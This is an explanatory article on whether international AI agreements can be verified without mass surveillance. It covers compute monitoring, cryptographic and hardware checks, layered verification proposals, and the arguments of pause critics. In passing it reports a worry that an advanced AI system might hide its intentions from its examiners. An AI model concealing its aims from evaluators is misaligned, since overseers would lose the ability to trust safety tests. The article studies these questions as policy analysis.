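# Can AI Agreements Be Verified Without Mass Surveillance? Privacy-Preserving Proposals Since 2023 and Their Critics

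## What verifying an AI agreement involves

Verification means checking that a party to an agreement is keeping its rules. Arms-control inspectors do this with missiles and uranium. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly studied how to do it with artificial intelligence, in case governments agree to cap the size of AI models, test them for dangerous abilities before release, or pause their development altogether. Rival states have little reason to hold back unless each can see that the others are doing the same. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds the condition that the checks should not compromise the security of an AI system or its owner's proprietary information.

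Critics of a pause have a larger worry, the surveillance objection, which holds that governments could enforce limits on AI only through broad, authoritarian surveillance of people and machines worldwide. They argue that an authority strong enough to run such a system could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, opposes even a global pause that achieved its aims, because he thinks the system needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny too much.

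A second view is that narrow, confidential checks would be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states could eventually confirm compliance through six largely independent layers of verification, while overseeing only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. It cautions that this depends on many technologies that engineers have yet to build or stress-test.

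People who hold the third view accept that limited monitoring may be worthwhile but doubt that it can ever be done without tradeoffs. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that every additional measure of assurance may expose something of strategic value, and every effort to limit the exposure leaves doubt. Daley's example is the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three, because an inspector might also be a spy. The two governments also disagreed on other matters, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive checking.

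### Why large-scale AI is easier to observe than most software

Developers build and run the most capable AI models using compute, which is processing power supplied mostly by specialized chips. Compute is harder to hide than most software, which a programmer can write on a laptop and copy at no cost. Building a model from data is called training, and running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference.

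Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the industry, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the EU threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a rule can also set its limit in FLOP per second. An inspector can estimate a machine's FLOP per second by counting its chips, but checking the total FLOP of a training run requires knowing what the chips did over weeks or months.

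Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts each of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 units, because it performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 in the same time.

Few companies make this hardware. A single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, produces roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Few companies own it, either. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The data centers that house the chips are conspicuous. The largest in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has the capacity of about 1.475 million H100s and draws 1,246 megawatts, enough for a mid-sized city. Epoch AI's *AI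 data centers* reports that by September 2026 its researchers had used satellite images and permit records to cover 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. They did this without access to anyone's machines or messages, which is some evidence that oversight of AI can begin without spying on people.

Outside observation has limits, however. That map still lacked more than half of the world's AI compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors a halt to AI development, stresses in its *Summary* of verification methods that most chips that run AI models can also train them, so finding a chip does not show how it is used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its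 computing in 2025 about evenly between serving customers and research, including training. An inspector who counted every one of OpenAI's chips would still not know which ones were used for research.

Smaller clusters are also harder to observe. At the ratio of power to capacity that Epoch AI gives for Colossus 2, a cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents would draw about four megawatts, a three-hundredth of what the Memphis site uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so such a cluster would be about 0.03% of the total. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls.

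### Declared and undeclared computing

In the scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues, a verifier checks the conduct of a prover, which may be a company or a government. The prover declares which large clusters of chips it owns and what it has used them for. The verifier then has two jobs. It must establish that the prover accurately described this computing and that the computing obeyed the rules, and it must establish that no large undeclared computing exists.

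Suppose a company declares that 20,000 of its chips spent three months training one model, and that the model passed an agreed safety test. It could be breaking the agreement in four ways:

- The declaration is false, and the chips trained some other model.
- The declaration is true, but the model or its training data broke a rule, and the company hopes that nobody will notice.
- The declared chips also did large jobs that the company left out.
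- The company has another cluster somewhere, which it never declared.

Checking declared computing addresses the first two faults, and searching for undeclared computing addresses the last two. A cheat needs only one of the four and will choose the one least likely to be discovered. If a verifier would catch each of the first three with 95% probability and the fourth with 20%, the whole system would catch a cheat with a probability of roughly 20%. Baker and colleagues add that a prover might commit several small violations that together make a large one. They suggest setting the threshold for each check below the overall limit, for example at half of it.

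The first three checks take place at sites that their owners have declared and, under an agreement, opened to inspection. The fourth requires searching for undeclared sites, and the surveillance objection is strongest there. Much of the engineering addresses the other checks. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record the traffic of known clusters, but leaves the undeclared clusters that the fourth check must find outside its scope.

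Baker and colleagues limit the task of verification in two ways. First, they leave out small-scale computing, partly because checking it could mean intruding on consumer hardware. They see this exclusion as a possible safeguard against government overreach, but concede that a powerful model might be dangerous even when its owner runs it on a small scale. Second, they separate verification from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites and reports apparent violations chiefly to the UN Security Council, but leaves the penalty to governments.

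Existing law does much less than this. Ansari reviewed the EU's AI Act, a 2023 American executive order that the next administration revoked, and Britain's voluntary arrangements, and found that all of them rely on developers' own figures for training compute. None has an independent technical way to check those figures.

### Checking a claim without seeing what lies behind it

Three techniques from computer security recur in the proposals for confidential checks. All three predate the debate on AI treaties.

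A **hash commitment** is a short fingerprint of data that lets others check later whether the data has changed, without revealing the data itself. A standard formula turns a file of any size into a string of, say, 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct a second file that matches it. For example, a laboratory might hand over the fingerprint of its training records in March, and in September the verifier might ask to see one month of those records under supervision. If the laboratory has rewritten anything since March, the fingerprints will not match. When the data is easy to guess, such as a yes or a no, the laboratory first mixes in a long random number so that nobody can find the answer by trying both. A laboratory can also fingerprint a false log, so the technique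 is useful only together with some way of testing what the log contains.

**Attestation** is a signed record, produced by hardware, of the software it loaded. Suppose the parties have agreed that every chip in a cluster must run a particular monitoring program. The verifier sends a chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a fingerprint of its software, joins it to the number, and signs both with a secret key installed at manufacture. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. Because the signed reply includes the fresh number, it can't be a recording of an earlier reply.

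Attestation becomes more useful alongside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a chip that hides data from the machine's operator. A company and a verifier could each read the program that will run the test, then load the encrypted model and the encrypted test questions into this area. Only the result would come out, with a signature showing which program produced it. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of this kind with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. These protections depend on the hardware, though. According to MIRI, the makers of current chips did not design them to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the secret key, and whoever holds the key can forge the signed statements.

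A **zero-knowledge proof** is a mathematical proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. In the usual illustration, a prover wants to show a color-blind verifier that two balls, one red and one green, differ in color without saying which is which. The verifier hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. The prover then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same color, the prover could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the verifier is almost certain that the colors differ but still doesn't know which ball is red. Computer versions use algebra instead of balls, and the prover can often send a single file that anyone can check. A laboratory might prove that the model with a given fingerprint came from a training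 run below the agreed limit, without revealing the model or the data.

Such a proof requires less trust in hardware than attestation does, but it covers only the statement that the prover chose to prove. Even a flawless proof about one training run provides no information about a second run in another building. Commitments and attestation have the same limit, because they also depend on a party coming forward with something to check.

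### Three kinds of privacy

Writers on all sides of this debate often mean different things by "privacy" or "confidentiality." Baker and colleagues use "confidentiality" to cover the privacy of people whose data AI systems hold, the intellectual property of companies, and the secrets of states.

Ordinary users need to protect their conversations with chatbots and any personal records that ended up in training data. They may have most reason to fear their own government. Verification could affect their privacy because the declarations that Baker and colleagues envisage would include usage data along with models and code, though only in a form that confidential technology protects.

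A company's valuable assets are its algorithms and its models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A rival who copied the weights would have the product without the cost of making it. States worry about what an adversary could learn from the inspection itself. Daley draws here on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that access that shows compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis. How much this matters depends on what is revealed. Baker and colleagues defend declaring data centers by pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

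A method can protect one of these interests and fail another. Satellite photographs reveal nothing about a chatbot's users but a good deal about a country's computing capacity. A trusted execution environment may protect a company's model from a commercial rival, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board does not expect that protection to hold against every state. Researchers who design confidential checks have mostly focused on protecting the secrets of companies and states, whereas the surveillance objection is mainly about citizens. Belrose also fears the power of whoever enforces a ban, and a check that leaked nothing could still serve an enforcer with too much power.

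### How far a mechanism has come

Policy papers tend to describe working products and untested ideas at the same level of abstraction. To correct this, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated the maturity of 20 hardware mechanisms on four levels, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". For treaties, it helps to add a fifth level at the top, because a device that works for a willing customer may fail against a government determined to cheat.

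| Stage | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design on paper | A published design, with nothing built | Tamper-proof counters inside a chip that record its FLOP |
| Laboratory prototype | A version that works under controlled conditions | Software that recognizes AI training from power and network readings |
| Field test | A trial on real organizations' systems | The UK institute's confidential test with Anthropic and OpenMined |
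| Commercial use | Routine sale or operation | Trusted execution environments on Nvidia chips |
| Use in an international agreement | States rely on it to check one another | On-site inspections under the START nuclear treaties |

The stages measure experience with a mechanism, but experience with friendly users is weak evidence of security against hostile ones. The training detector in the table reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, and Ansari rates it deployable wherever cloud companies cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Trusted execution environments are already on the market, but Baker and colleagues expect the current versions to be hackable.

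Experts disagree widely about how long the remaining development would take. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for hardware-based checks fit for use between states, and they ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough to matter. Ansari also found that the mechanisms treaties need most, including on-chip counters and cryptographic proofs of training, are the least mature.

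## The case that enforcement would need a surveillance state

The fullest statements of the surveillance objection date from September 2023, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who study how to do the most good, held a week of debate on pausing AI. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangerous technologies, had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nora Belrose, who then studied the inner workings of AI models at the research group EleutherAI, contributed "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". Most of the essay argues that a pause would damage AI safety research and make sudden, dangerous jumps in AI abilities more likely. Belrose also thought governments highly unlikely to agree on a global pause, and expected a partial one to drive research to places with weaker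 safety rules. Only one paragraph discusses the danger of tyranny, and it refers readers to two companion essays. One of them, Matthew Barnett's "The possibility of an indefinite AI pause", sets out the reasoning at length.

Neither Belrose nor Barnett opposes all limits on AI. In the discussion, Belrose endorsed regulation based on tests for dangerous abilities. Barnett was sympathetic to licenses for powerful systems and uncertain about a brief pause. He worried about restrictions that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end. He put the chance of this at between 10% and 50%, partly because a temporary ban can outlive its purpose. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that later became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett expected an AI pause to be at least as hard to end if governments demanded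 proof of safety first, since an advanced system might hide its intentions from its examiners.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, the two essays make this argument:

1. A pause must cover the whole world, because any country that stays outside can keep building AI and grow rich and powerful from it.
2. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so the compute needed to build a dangerous system keeps falling.
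3. Enforcers must therefore police ever smaller users, and eventually private computers and ordinary research.
4. A body with enough power to do that worldwide could entrench itself and refuse to give the power up.
5. Permanent tyranny would itself be a catastrophe, on the scale of the one that supporters of a pause want to prevent.

Only the claim about falling compute is purely empirical, since engineers can measure each year how much computing a given ability requires. Whether a global pause is needed depends partly on facts about who can build advanced AI and partly on which governments would sign. Whether policing would spread to small users depends partly on the empirical question of what inspectors can detect and partly on how small a violation governments decide to tolerate. Entrenchment is a political prediction, and the claim that permanent tyranny would be bad is a moral judgment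 that few people on either side dispute.

Barnett uses tax havens to argue that a pause on AI would need to be global. Governments share an interest in taxing capital, yet tax havens persist because a country that cuts its rate attracts capital from other countries. He thinks the reward for defecting from an AI pause would be far larger, perhaps enough to make one country richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Enforcing the pause might then require war against countries that refused to join. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) likewise argues that many nations would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were advancing. He rejects both global bans and mass surveillance, and asks whether such measures could create bigger existential risks than the ones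 they address.

Supporters of limits accept much of this. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for real monitoring and strict international enforcement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common capability limits. Fauchet (2026) replied in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that American limits would be symbolic at best if China and Europe followed different rules. He left open whether companies, governments or an independent body should check compliance. For now, "global" might mean only a handful of parties, because a few companies and countries hold most of the world's AI chips, but critics answer that this concentration will not last.

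### How fast the compute requirement could fall

Barnett starts with an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. From this he infers that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. That amount of computing is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The finished system might run on a consumer device, since the brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and uses about 12 watts.

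He then notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban on the hardware raised its price by 1,000%, to eleven times the old level, about three and a half halvings would cancel the increase. That would take seven to ten years at the historical rate.

Algorithms have improved faster still. Barnett cites a highly uncertain estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. Ten years at that rate would reduce the requirement about 10,000-fold. A training run that now takes 10^25 FLOP would then take about 10^21, which a single H100 could perform in about a month.

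It is bold to assume that a rate of algorithmic progress measured on image recognition will hold for a decade. Researchers under a pause would also have less compute for their experiments. Barnett thinks this would not slow them much, because most algorithmic progress comes from small-scale work. If he is wrong, a cap on large training runs would also slow the research that makes the cap obsolete.

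Some people who want to restrain AI accept the general point. Joe Carlsmith, who produced the brain estimate that Barnett used, is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues that societies should try hard to gain the option of slowing down. But he accepts that algorithmic research is harder to monitor than chips, so any compute that escapes control becomes more potent as algorithms improve. He thinks this could significantly limit how long an agreement would last, especially between governments that do not trust each other.

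### From data centers to private computers

If the computing requirement keeps falling, enforcers can either stop the research that lowers it or police smaller and smaller amounts of computing. Barnett thinks stopping the research would take an unprecedented global monitoring apparatus and a police force to suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech. To show what policing small users might involve, he quotes a vignette by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about cheap technologies that could destroy civilization. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send a continuous feed to software, and officers review anything suspicious. Barnett concludes that a global police state is plausibly the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades. He calls this conclusion uncertain and says he is not accusing supporters of a pause of wanting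 such a state.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a version of the charge that does not assume a world government. They criticize "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. They write that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and rivals can match the best models within months. To contain capabilities, they argue, a government would have to restrict models that anyone can download, then license new releases, and perhaps limit where researchers may travel. Each new technology would prompt similar demands, resulting in "a permanent expansion of government powers" over what people can build, publish and research.

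Kapoor and Narayanan are mostly writing about controls on who may release and use AI. Those controls would reach further into ordinary life than a cap on the largest training runs, so their argument is weaker against a narrow treaty. They also give less weight to advanced chips as a bottleneck than treaty designers do. But if small training runs became dangerous, a treaty that covered only large ones would face the same pressure to expand.

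Critics argue that enforcement strong enough to work would be dangerous, but that anything mild enough to be acceptable would be easy to evade. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, an analysis from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, assumes that the American government would not raid companies suspected of unauthorized training. The government also lacks the staff and technology to verify a nationwide moratorium. Companies and universities would certify their own compliance, and the government would depend largely on whistleblowers to discover violations.

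Supporters of a ban reply that the dilemma does not exist yet. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the same website as the page on reluctant nations, argues that a ban today need not be particularly invasive, because building a cutting-edge AI takes a very large number of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. It concedes that meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, and proposes stopping both kinds of progress now. That would reduce the need to police small users, but it would require restricting research, which is the part of Barnett's argument that involves free speech. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggest that every policy may have a "breakdown point" at which training runs become too small to police.

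### Whether the enforcer could entrench itself

Belrose writes of permanent tyranny, and Barnett gives two reasons why a police state's effects might outlast the pause. The first is that habits persist. More than three decades after reunification, eastern Germans are still more likely than western Germans to vote for socialist politicians, and he fears distrust and corruption could similarly survive a global surveillance regime. The second is that after centuries without technological progress, people might come to see its absence as natural.

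Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 debate on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that researchers cannot learn whether a superintelligent system is safe without building at least large parts of it. A ban, he said, would therefore have to exempt some approved group, which would hold a monopoly and might become "a global governmental cartel". Carlsmith is similarly concerned that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power and centralize AI development.

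The investor Peter Thiel has made the charge in religious terms. Reason (2025) reported that in a series of lectures Thiel named Bostrom and the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for a world government to stop science. In a later essay with Sam Wolfe, Thiel described the Antichrist as a benevolent administrator who appeals to existential risk to justify sweeping authority. Fortune (2026) observed that this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel. That resemblance is a fair reason to suspect Thiel's motives, but it does not answer Belrose or Barnett, whose case depends on the cost of computing.

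The historical precedents are mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed building secret access into it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions. By contrast, after terrorists began using dynamite, the FBI's surveillance apparatus grew and the country accepted it. David Manheim, who also wrote for the 2023 debate, pointed out in a comment on Belrose's essay that treaties had mostly contained nuclear weapons without producing a world government. That comparison is encouraging for an agreement that covers large, conspicuous facilities, but less helpful for one that has to become stricter every few years.

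A reader of Barnett's essay objected that citizens and governments would almost certainly rather abandon a pause than live under totalitarianism, so a pause that needed a police state would probably collapse before anyone built one. Barnett replied that societies have tended to organize on ever larger scales, and that he did not consider a totalitarian world government extremely unlikely. If the reader is right, falling compute requirements are mainly a reason to expect a pause to fail.

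### The estimate of a 30 to 40% chance of tyranny

In a reply to Manheim beneath *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* on September 21, 2023, Belrose gave a "ballpark" chance of tyranny of 30 to 40% if a global pause works. Belrose also gave a 1 to 2% chance of existential catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI, meaning a failure to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Belrose showed no calculation for either figure, so they are best read as expressing how much each danger worried Belrose.

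The first figure applies only if a pause succeeds, which Belrose thought unlikely. If the chance of success were 5%, for instance, campaigning for a pause would carry about a 2% risk of tyranny.

Whether a successful pause would be worthwhile depends heavily on the second figure. If the two disasters are equally bad and all other effects are ignored, a pause is worthwhile only when *r* × *D* is greater than *T*. Here *D* is the chance of an AI catastrophe without a pause, *r* is the share of that chance that a pause removes, and *T* is the chance of tyranny that it adds.

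At the midpoints of Belrose's ranges, *D* is 1.5% and *T* is 35%, so even a pause that removed all of the danger from AI would create more than twenty times as much risk as it eliminated. With the same *T*, the break-even value of *D* is 35% for a pause that removes all of the danger and 70% for one that removes half. A person who put *D* at 50% would therefore favor the first pause but oppose the second.

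People disagree enormously about *D*. In the podcast debate, Ball put it at 0.01%, but later said he had made the number up on the spot because he did not consider the concept serious. The host, Nathan Labenz, could see no argument that would bring his own estimate below 1%. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the stakes of overregulating AI tiny compared with those of underregulating it, and thinks a halt would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time. Barnett agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and that the choice would be different if a catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he found the evidence for that too abstract.

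The value of *T* is just as open to dispute. It should count only the tyranny that a pause adds, and Barnett acknowledged a decent argument that AI itself makes totalitarianism easier. *T* also depends on which institution enforces the pause. Manheim asked whether Belrose was imagining a new world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with multilateral inspections. Belrose answered on September 24 that an ordinary treaty was possible, but that a successful pause would very likely need global governance, the main path to tyranny in the estimate. The 30 to 40% estimate is therefore already based on the assumption that narrow checks would probably not be enough.

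Better verification could lower *T*, but how far *T* must fall depends on *D*. For someone who shares Belrose's view of AI risk, verification would have to cut the added chance of tyranny from 30–40% to below 1 or 2%, even if the pause worked perfectly. Someone who put the danger from AI at 20% would need a much smaller reduction.

### What would defeat each premise

The claim that enforcement requires a surveillance state rests on a series of steps, from the need for a global pause to the entrenchment of the enforcer, and all of them must hold. If a verification mechanism made one step false, the claim would fail, though critics could still oppose a pause for other reasons.

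| Premise | What a verification mechanism would have to show |
|---|---|
| A pause must be global | The states that control most AI chips can check one another, and nobody outside the agreement can assemble enough chips for a forbidden system without their noticing |
| The compute needed keeps falling | The checks would still work after years of better algorithms, or could themselves confirm limits on new chips; no mechanism can refute the trend itself |
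| Policing must reach ever smaller users | Inspectors can catch every violation that matters by checking chip factories and large clusters, without access to private computers, messages or research papers |
| The enforcer could entrench itself | The equipment cannot collect more than the parties agreed, no single party controls it, and members can detect abuse and withdraw |
| Permanent tyranny is a catastrophe | Nothing, because this is a moral judgment; a mechanism can only make tyranny less likely |

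## The case that narrow, confidential checks are enough

The main reply to the surveillance objection is that inspectors could leave small users alone. Baker and colleagues would check only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, so they would not check someone with a gaming computer or a university group with a few dozen chips. Inspectors would visit industrial sites, as nuclear inspectors visit enrichment plants, and would have no reason to search homes or read messages.

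### Why a limit on scope might work

An H100 running at full speed performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so two thousand of them would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, slightly more than the EU's threshold of 10^25. The proposed checks would therefore start at roughly the size of training run that European law already singles out.

Baker and colleagues give practical reasons for stopping there. Inspectors often rely on random samples and approximate measurements, so they may be unable to tell a small violation from statistical noise. A much higher limit, however, might exclude future models that threaten national security. Baker and colleagues avoid tying the limit to today's best chips because consumers may own equally powerful ones in a few years. Raising the limit as consumer chips improve would keep home computers outside the system, but better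 algorithms would meanwhile reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs.

Plan A, an international agreement proposed by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, supports the case for narrow checks. According to a summary by Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare, and monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new center. Each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify the results, so the plan would not need the single world authority that Belrose feared. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared projects.

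The remaining 1% would still be 160,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate that 16 million were operating at the end of 2025. Most of these chips would presumably belong to owners with too few for a large training run. But a government that gathered 3% of them would have nearly 5,000, which exceeds the limit that Baker and colleagues suggest.

Supporters can also argue that precise checks would replace cruder controls and leave many people freer than they are now. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which affects harmless uses as well as military ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify what buyers did with the chips, governments might no longer need such broad bans.

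### Six layers of evidence

Within this limited scope, Baker and colleagues want several kinds of evidence, so that anyone who evades one kind must still evade the others. They propose six layers of verification, which fall into three groups: features built into the chips, devices attached to them, and information from people.

| Layer | What it would do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
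| On-chip security features | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | The most detailed evidence | Unsolved security problems, including suppliers that a rival state does not trust |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept traffic between chips and compare it with declared work | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
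| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments test whether declared work adds up to the expected total | Can work with existing chips | Analysts probably need separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through narrow, non-public channels | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie successfully |
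| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | A state can act alone | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Each layer contains some method for catching every kind of violation, from a false declaration to a hidden cluster, so a complete layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself. If each of the six layers had only a 20% chance of exposing a hidden cluster, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%.

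Adding a layer helps less when it can fail for the same reason as another. Whistleblower programs and interviews both depend on someone being willing to talk or bad at lying, so a small, loyal team could defeat both. That is why Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely" independent and combine human sources with technical ones.

The layers also differ in how soon they could be ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until engineers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation, but they include national intelligence, which is ordinary spying. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend most on the methods with the fewest technical protections for privacy.

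Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could itself do harm by exposing sensitive information, hindering innovation, and centralizing information and power. They note that improved lie detectors might make interviews more useful but warn that governments could abuse them. For devices that could also enforce the rules directly by blocking forbidden work, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

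As another safeguard, they would limit checks to large-scale computing, but that limit depends more on the agreement than on the equipment. They note that on-chip features and network taps give full visibility into a chip's code and data exchanges, and might also allow checks on small-scale uses of the most advanced models. A government that later wanted to widen the monitoring would already have some of the tools.

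### Physical access in place of missing technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors' physical access to the machines "can often substitute" for technology that is not ready. They concede that the vast majority of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of research, but conclude that states with substantial political will could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon.

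Their clearest example is checking where chips are. A chip could prove its location to a distant server, but this probably requires better protection against tampering than current chips have. Governments could immediately begin a low-tech version, in which inspectors visit the data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.

Physical access also makes it possible to restrict what chips do without revealing their work. Chips training a large model must exchange huge amounts of data, while the text a finished model produces takes up very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for instance, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to examine and monitor the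 cables but would not need to see any code.

This substitution looks fairly harmless for ordinary citizens, because the cameras would point at racks of chips. Governments would find it harder to accept because, as Khrushchev worried, an inspector might also be a spy. Scher and Thiergart thus replace an engineering problem with a diplomatic one, and their optimism depends on governments being frightened enough of AI to open their data centers.

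### A data center that both sides trust

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a scheme meant to reduce what the party being checked must reveal. That party's data centers would contain hardware used only to produce evidence for verification. The parties would also jointly build and guard a neutral data center, where they could examine that evidence without either side seeing the other's secrets.

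A check would take place in three steps:

1. While the prover's chips work, the verification hardware makes hash commitments to the code, models and data that they use.
2. The prover later sends the original material, in encrypted form, to the neutral data center, where software confirms that it matches the commitments.
3. The neutral center tests whether the material follows the rules, and releases only the results. The verifier can keep its tests secret too, so that the prover cannot prepare for them.

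The commitments could come from confidential-computing features that some leading chips already have, or from new devices in the network. Using both would give the parties two independent sources of evidence. Harack and colleagues think engineers might develop and deploy off-chip devices in as little as several months of focused work, whereas entirely new on-chip mechanisms would take years to spread. They still rate rules for data-center computing as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

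Harack and colleagues chose pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and agreements that cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. If the scheme works under those conditions, it should also work for a simpler agreement. The neutral data center is probably the least plausible part, since it would hold material that intelligence services would want to steal. The paper lists a realistic plan for building one among the subjects that need more research.

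The scheme may also offer a way to restrain the enforcer. Several competent parties would inspect the same hardware and code, so each could look for secret functions that another had added. However, these parties would be states, and citizens would have to rely on at least one of them caring about their privacy.

### Checking the software instead of the conversations

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the most direct answer to the fear of mass surveillance. Gloria Z wrote the post, about trusted execution environments (TEEs), during a MIRI fellowship, and it does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. Gloria Z considers the loss of personal privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible failures, and mentions people who already accept that loss as a "freedom tax" for safety. The post calls the choice between verifiability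 and privacy "perhaps a false dichotomy".

Proponents argue that an auditor can check how a system handles data without looking at the data. Suppose an agreement requires every request to an AI model to pass through a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The auditor could read the program that contains the filter, then use hardware attestation to confirm that the system is running exactly that program, instead of collecting everybody's chats and searching them for violations. The chats would remain encrypted, and a second private system with its own privacy rules could judge the requests that the filter flagged.

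Gloria Z notes that an independent auditor could use the same method to verify that a government was not misusing AI for surveillance. If governments accepted such audits, verification equipment could protect citizens as well as restrict laboratories.

Commercial demand may also help. Apple, WhatsApp and Google have built private AI services on trusted execution environments because customers want assurance that the provider cannot read their data. Verifiers could adapt these products instead of persuading companies to install something entirely new. But a company that wants to reassure its customers has little reason to make its system withstand a hostile government, which might have physical access to the chips and influence over their manufacturer.

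The proposal also has a gap that better encryption would not close. An attestation describes one program, but the same machine could run another without the auditor knowing. Gloria Z considers a data center that hides 100 of its 10,000 chips. In about 100 days, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. The auditor must therefore account for nearly all of a site's computing, and Gloria Z lists this among the problems that have no settled design.

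### How small a cluster could still matter

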